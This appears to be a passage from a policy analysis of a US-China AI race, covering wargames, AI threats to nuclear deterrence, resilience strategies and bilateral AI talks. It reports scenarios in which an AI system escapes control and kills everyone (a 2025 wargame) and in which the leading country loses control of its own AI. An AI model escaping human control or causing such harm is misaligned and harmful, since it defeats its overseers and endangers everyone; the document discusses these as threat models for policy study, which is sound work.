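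Analysts disagree about whether it would help if each side knew more about the other. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Uncertainty does cause some wars, because governments misjudge what the other side will accept. But Powell points out that better information can also make war more likely, if it convinces a state that its rival is one it should fight rather than accommodate. Britain, for example, became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of Hitler's aims.

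The same could happen with AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the United States and China are each unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power over an apparently harmless activity, partly because policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. According to the paper, war would become much more likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Openness would therefore help most if a project was less advanced than its rivals feared.

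Mueller adds that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than the actual rate of progress. He also thinks China might not want to attack, because it might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work, copy the results and put them to better use. Neither the two-period model nor Abraham and colleagues' game allows for a country content to come second because it can gain more that way.

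### What people choose in exercises

Exercises can test modelers' assumptions about how people reason when they do not know the size of the prize. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario in RAND's "Day After AGI" series. Participants acted as senior American officials in a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser, and had to recommend a course of action to the president.

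In the first turn, participants read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asked for government support, saying it had passed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI. Participants had to judge whether either claim was credible before they could decide how much time they had.

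Participants disagreed about what would happen if China reached AGI first. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive action, which the government could take only by shortening its usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider options that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Participants who worried more about threats to humanity than about falling behind were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

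This fits the commitment problem, in which a larger expected loss makes an early attack more attractive. It also resembles Japan's rushed decision in 1941. But the exercise does not prove that the belief caused the aggressive advice. Participants came to their own beliefs, so those who already favoured a hard line on China may have been more willing to believe in a first-mover advantage. RAND could test this by telling some randomly chosen groups that experts expect the advantage to last and telling others that experts expect it to fade.

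The exercise also had only an American side. China's programme was scripted, so the results cannot show how Beijing would respond to the participants' recommendations.

Other exercises include both the United States and China. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a 2025 session of the game Intelligence Rising in Paris, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Neither side spent anything on safety research in the early turns. When the game reached 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model escaped and killed everyone.

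The players' choice to race is some evidence of how mutual suspicion works among informed people, but the extinction is not evidence, because the game's designers built in their view that powerful AI will arrive soon and is likely to be dangerous. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, wanted players to leave with a stronger sense of how quickly things could go wrong. Katzke and Futerman support their claim that a race could cause a war by citing a study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which teams that fell behind regularly went to war. That support is limited for the same reason, since teams are more likely to attack if, under the rules, losing the race may mean losing everything.

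Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that from 2022 American officials met in the White House Situation Room to plan for AGI, partly by simulating a contest between the two countries. He would not disclose how those exercises ended, and the details are classified, so outsiders cannot check what the officials assumed the winner would gain.

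## Assessments of what a rival's AI lead could do

The gain from winning an AI race depends partly on what the loser still has. In 1983 the Scowcroft Commission assessed the vulnerability of U.S. missile silos by considering what else would survive a Soviet attack. A country that fell behind in AI would still have its allies, its industry and, if it was a nuclear power, its nuclear weapons. Current measurements suggest it would also have models about as good as the leader's were a few months earlier. A lead would be decisive only if the leader could overcome all of these, or make them irrelevant, before the follower caught up.

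### The case for a decisive advantage

The usual argument starts with self-improvement, which could widen a small lead until a model a few months old was obsolete. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, presents an extreme version in which the winner's monopoly is almost permanent and fatal for the loser. It concludes that the threat of mutual destruction would no longer deter anyone, so each government would release a system it knew to be unsafe rather than let the other go first. That conclusion holds only if the winner would take everything, even from a country that could still destroy the winner's cities.

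Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might allow a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim unable to reply with a cyberattack of its own. A nuclear power could still reply with other weapons, unless the attack also reached the systems that control them.

The most detailed assessment, Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), argues that a disarming strike on a rival's nuclear forces has always been physically possible but far too expensive. An attacker would have to prevent a launch on warning, destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and silo, shoot down any missiles that survived, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The country leading in AI could then afford radar satellites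 to spot submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce the strike's death toll from millions to tens of thousands.

The tenfold figure is hard to derive from Pimpale's evidence. At two American rocket companies, research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 percent, and the direct cost of what they sold 31 to 51 percent. If AI made the first two categories free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, direct costs would also have to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale thinks components could become much cheaper. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand.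 Such large savings are plausible for specialised instruments made in small numbers, but less so for raw materials and welding.

Pimpale compares the two sides by how much each must spend to counter each additional weapon the other builds. In one example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's cost a hundredfold, to $100,000. If AI cut it only tenfold, the interceptor would cost as much as the missile, and the leader would have to outspend its rival to stay ahead.

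The projects would also take years. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of its radar constellation in 2028. A lead of a few months would end long before the whole system was working, so the argument holds only if the lead lasts or grows.

### Submarines

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, concludes that AI's effect on stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities.

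If that article is right, much depends on whether AI could find the submarines, the hardest part of most nuclear forces to attack.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that an AI lead could undermine nuclear deterrence. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, they considered each kind of nuclear force in turn. A search for submarines would cover tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mostly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. Underwater drones could extend the search, but most cannot operate for long or easily communicate in secret, and a navy would need enormous numbers of them.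 The other side could also jam the sensors, sabotage them or mislead them with recordings of submarines.

The attacker also has to find every submarine at once. Suppose a country has ten at sea and each has a 5 percent chance of escaping, independently of the rest. At least one would escape about 40 percent of the time, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a method that found one submarine might find them all, and a decoy that worked against it once might work everywhere. Planners of an attack on silos faced the same problem of shared errors.

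Pimpale is more optimistic about detection, and points out that some laser sensors in orbit can spot submarines at depths of up to about 200 metres. But these sensors need clear weather, and the wakes that radar can detect appear only in certain conditions. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

Some historical evidence supports the idea of a temporary window. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But the Navy never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet nuclear force.

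### Mobile missiles

Russian and Chinese mobile launchers look more exposed, because AI is already good at finding vehicles in large sets of images. The United States probably collects more satellite and aircraft data than its analysts can review. Software trained on pictures of the launchers could shrink the area where each might be hiding, so an attacker would need fewer warheads to cover it.

The defences are cheap, however. A country can hang netting over roads, build decoys, move its launchers at night or under cloud, and drive them faster. In a crisis it could also attack the satellites. A follower could therefore protect its launchers without matching the leader's AI. Some of these precautions carry risks, since launchers that move faster have more accidents.

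### Command systems

An attacker might try to stop the order to fire nuclear weapons rather than destroy the weapons themselves. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries' bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit.

Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to change the nuclear balance, but the hardest to assess. A hacker would probably need lasting access to the enemy's networks, and discovery could look like the start of a nuclear attack. The hacker also could not rehearse on the real system. Pimpale thinks hackers might delay or confuse a warning system, but does not expect them to switch it off outright. Even a delay could help an attacker who was hunting for submarines and launchers at the same time.

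The weapons themselves give hackers little to attack. Lawfare points out that the first nuclear bombs contained no computing equipment and that missiles can fly on 1950s technology. Cutting off the leadership may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the crew what to do if an attack has destroyed the country.

### Windows that open before defences catch up

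These doubts depend on the follower having time to react. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast a threatened country adapts. "Windows of vulnerability" open when the advantage arrives faster than the country can adapt. This could happen because AI improves very suddenly or because a government is slow to respond.

The length of such a window would depend on how visible the advance was. A rival would notice if the leader filled the ocean with sensors or launched thousands of interceptors, but it might not notice if the leader became much better at reading pictures it already had. Suppose the leader needs three months to put such a method to use, and its rival needs nine months to build decoys once it learns of the danger. The window lasts six months if the rival learns of it when the leader starts, and eighteen months if it learns a year later.

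But secrecy makes the advantage harder to use for coercion, the danger that most worried Nitze. A leading country that wanted to frighten its rival would have to reveal what it could do, and the rival could then start building decoys. A hidden advantage is useful mainly for an attack. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system's list of every Chinese nuclear weapon, with no way to test it before firing hundreds of warheads.

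Analysts also disagree about how much success an attacker would need. Many academics hold that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10 percent could still devastate the United States. American policy has long given some weight to limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Nitze and Harold Brown had a similar disagreement in 1977. AI could embolden a government that values limiting damage, even if a disarming strike never became reliable.

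### Turning AGI into power

A country might hope to dominate its rivals by becoming much richer or better at influence and espionage, without countering their nuclear forces. Winter-Levy accepts that new forms of power could matter a great deal but, like Fearon, points to North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they cannot make it give up things it cares about.

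Stokes's report for CNAS identifies five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects at home and abroad. The last two could weaken the country that gets AGI first. To benefit from the other three, a country would still have to put AGI to practical use. An excellent missile design, for example, does little for a country that cannot build the missile in quantity.

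Jeffrey Ding's research suggests that turning an AI lead into military power takes a long time. In ChinAI, he says he found long delays across more than ten general-purpose technologies, meaning those that many industries can use. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. Anthropic expects AI to be different, and argues that a government could field a new capability in targeting or drone swarms "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that a lot of evidence suggests people have overhyped the use of AI in drones.

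Ding also doubts that China would adopt equally good models faster than the United States. He notes that Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. If that pattern holds for AI, China could have models as good as America's and still benefit less from them.

AI could spread faster than electricity did, partly because people can use it through computers they already have and partly because it can help write the software needed to apply it. Ding responds to this objection with an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to redefine their own jobs. Ding infers that a whole economy or army would need much longer to adjust.

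The example also shows that a small team can adjust quickly. A unit that looks for flaws in enemy networks may not be much larger, and it can adjust without waiting for the rest of the country to change. Ding's evidence is therefore stronger against sudden economic or military dominance than against a sudden advantage in hacking. An AI lead is most likely to produce a short window in fields where a few people can use a new model immediately.

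### What the remedies do to a rival's fears

Export controls slow the follower down, but they also give it reason to expect worse to come. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead to allow more time for managing risks and to gain leverage in negotiations. The controls could provide that leverage if Beijing believes Washington would relax them in return for something, but Beijing has less reason to negotiate if it thinks they are permanent. Ding warns that tighter controls would also make cooperation on safety harder, especially if governments later want to use features built into chips to check that both sides are keeping an agreement.

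Preventive attack is much more frightening because the follower has to worry about a strike as well as a widening gap. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that fear of sabotage will restrain both sides. Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The threat could also encourage a final rush to build superintelligence, because a country that reached it before the attack might be able to block the attack.

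Negotiated limits could reduce both sides' fears. Pimpale suggests limiting satellite constellations, interceptors or the compute used for military research, but notes that a leader has little reason to sign a treaty that helps only its rival. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a much larger bargain in which governments would delay superintelligence until 2040, publish all AI research and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They would also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a deliberate counterpart to the nuclear stalemate. The plan would remove the lead that makes the follower afraid, but the United States would have to give up an advantage that Anthropic and others want to extend.

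### Resilience as a substitute for retaliation

Mazarr thinks the sabotage proposal reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's confidence that it could retaliate. He wants to recreate that confidence.

His proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, rests on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Biology and strategy, for instance, may be too complicated for extra intelligence to yield quick results. No single moment would then allow one country to subdue the other. Mazarr expects a series of smaller dangers, such as terrorists designing a pathogen or an AI system escaping control. He recommends four things:

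- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would avoid using new capabilities in ways that looked like an attempt at domination.
- American intelligence would follow Chinese AI closely and watch for accidents and misuse everywhere.
- The United States would keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind.
- It would disperse, hide, harden and duplicate its AI infrastructure, strengthen its networks and power supplies, and prepare the public for disruption.

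Mazarr gives most weight to the last of these. A country that could keep working after an attack, and still had many ways to hit back, would have less reason to panic about a rival's progress. The measures partly conflict, though, because hidden data centres are harder to monitor. Mazarr admits that the promises would also be difficult to trust.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, which RAND published in April 2026, applies an idea from nuclear planning to the shocks of the transition to AGI. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before retaliating, as opposed to launching on warning. Frelinger and Mueller think the most serious danger is an all-out race driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

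According to an anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller argue that a policy of racing relies on five assumptions: that the United States will reach AGI first, that the benefits will come quickly, that rivals will not lash out, that the advantage will last, and that society will cope with the disruption. If each were independently 80 percent likely, the chance of all five holding would be only about one in three.

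The review describes proposals for a National Intelligence Center for AI, which would look for dangerous military uses of AI by other countries, and a Strategic AI Response Agency, which would speed up the development of countermeasures. If China used AI to build better drone swarms, for example, the United States would try to defeat the swarms rather than the model that helped design them. The government would also harden and disperse AI infrastructure and protect key staff.

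According to the review, it is contradictory to doubt that spies could tell when a rival was close to AGI but expect them to spot dangerous applications in time. The two tasks differ, because satellites, interceptors and undersea sensors leave physical traces, while a model's progress may leave none. But the objection is stronger for hacking and image analysis, where a dangerous application may be only software.

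The review also raises the question of how Beijing would interpret American hardening. Beijing might see it as preparation for a bid for dominance, much as Team B saw Soviet bunkers as evidence of plans to win a nuclear war. If AI improved itself fast enough, countermeasures could arrive too late, so rideout suits a long rivalry better than a jump in capability within weeks.

Resilience would be useful even if no rival ever attacked. RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that AI accidents may become routine, and that the country that handles them best could gain more from AI than the one that built the best models first.

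### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI but have not agreed to limit it. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a new round of AI safety talks in Beijing in May 2026. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argued that the talks would help Washington learn about Chinese advances and weaknesses. The talks could also help Beijing learn about American advances and weaknesses.

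Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that a second summit, in Washington in September, ended without a formal AI agreement. It did produce a regular dialogue and a plan for a channel to report AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. The next exchange was due in November.

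By 12 November, U.S. and Chinese officials were still developing a direct channel for alerts about AI incidents and also planned to compare methods of testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

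A working communication channel could keep one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. It would do little to reduce the fear of falling behind, because neither government has offered to slow down or to show the other how advanced its AI is.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

AI has no agreed counterpart to assured retaliation. Proposed substitutes include resilience, threats of sabotage and mutually assured compute destruction, but nobody has tested any of them in a crisis. This strengthens the window claim, because a country that falls behind in AI has no equivalent of a hidden missile submarine to restore the balance. If it has nuclear weapons, they still limit what the leader could force it to accept, so the gap matters most for countries without them and for disputes too small to justify a nuclear threat.

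Inspectors also cannot count a model's abilities, whereas satellites could photograph missile silos and SALT II could limit launchers. This makes a window of vulnerability easier to imagine and harder to disprove, which strengthens the fear without adding evidence that the window exists. It also makes a lead harder to exploit through threats, since the leader may be unable to prove what it has. The weapons that AI helps to build may be easier to count. Pimpale's interceptors and satellites would be visible, and a treaty could limit them even if it could not limit the models.

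The AI race also has no known end point. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, while Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. *Contain and verify*, by a former OpenAI researcher, says that being first to build a powerful system would not be enough for a good outcome. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Winning arms races*, asks advocates of racing what they would do with a lead of a year or two before their rivals caught up. Aschenbrenner's answer, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* of *Situational Awareness*, is that American leadership could lead to a system for preventing the spread of superintelligence. But a nuclear-armed rival might refuse to join. The lack of a known end point weakens the claim that a particular year will be decisive, unless AI self-improvement gives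 the leader a permanent lead.

Finally, the leader may lose control of its own system. *The Hopium Wars* argues that machines would be the only winners of a race between the United States and China.

If that essay is right, a lead does not protect the country that has it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, alliances and everything else. That question becomes harder to answer as the expected advantage becomes more decisive.

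This possibility weakens the case for rushing to use a window of opportunity, but it can strengthen the case for stopping a rival, because an accident by the rival might harm everyone. It also gives the leader a reason to accept limits that Pimpale's treaty lacks, because a slower pace would protect the leader from its own systems as well as its rival's.
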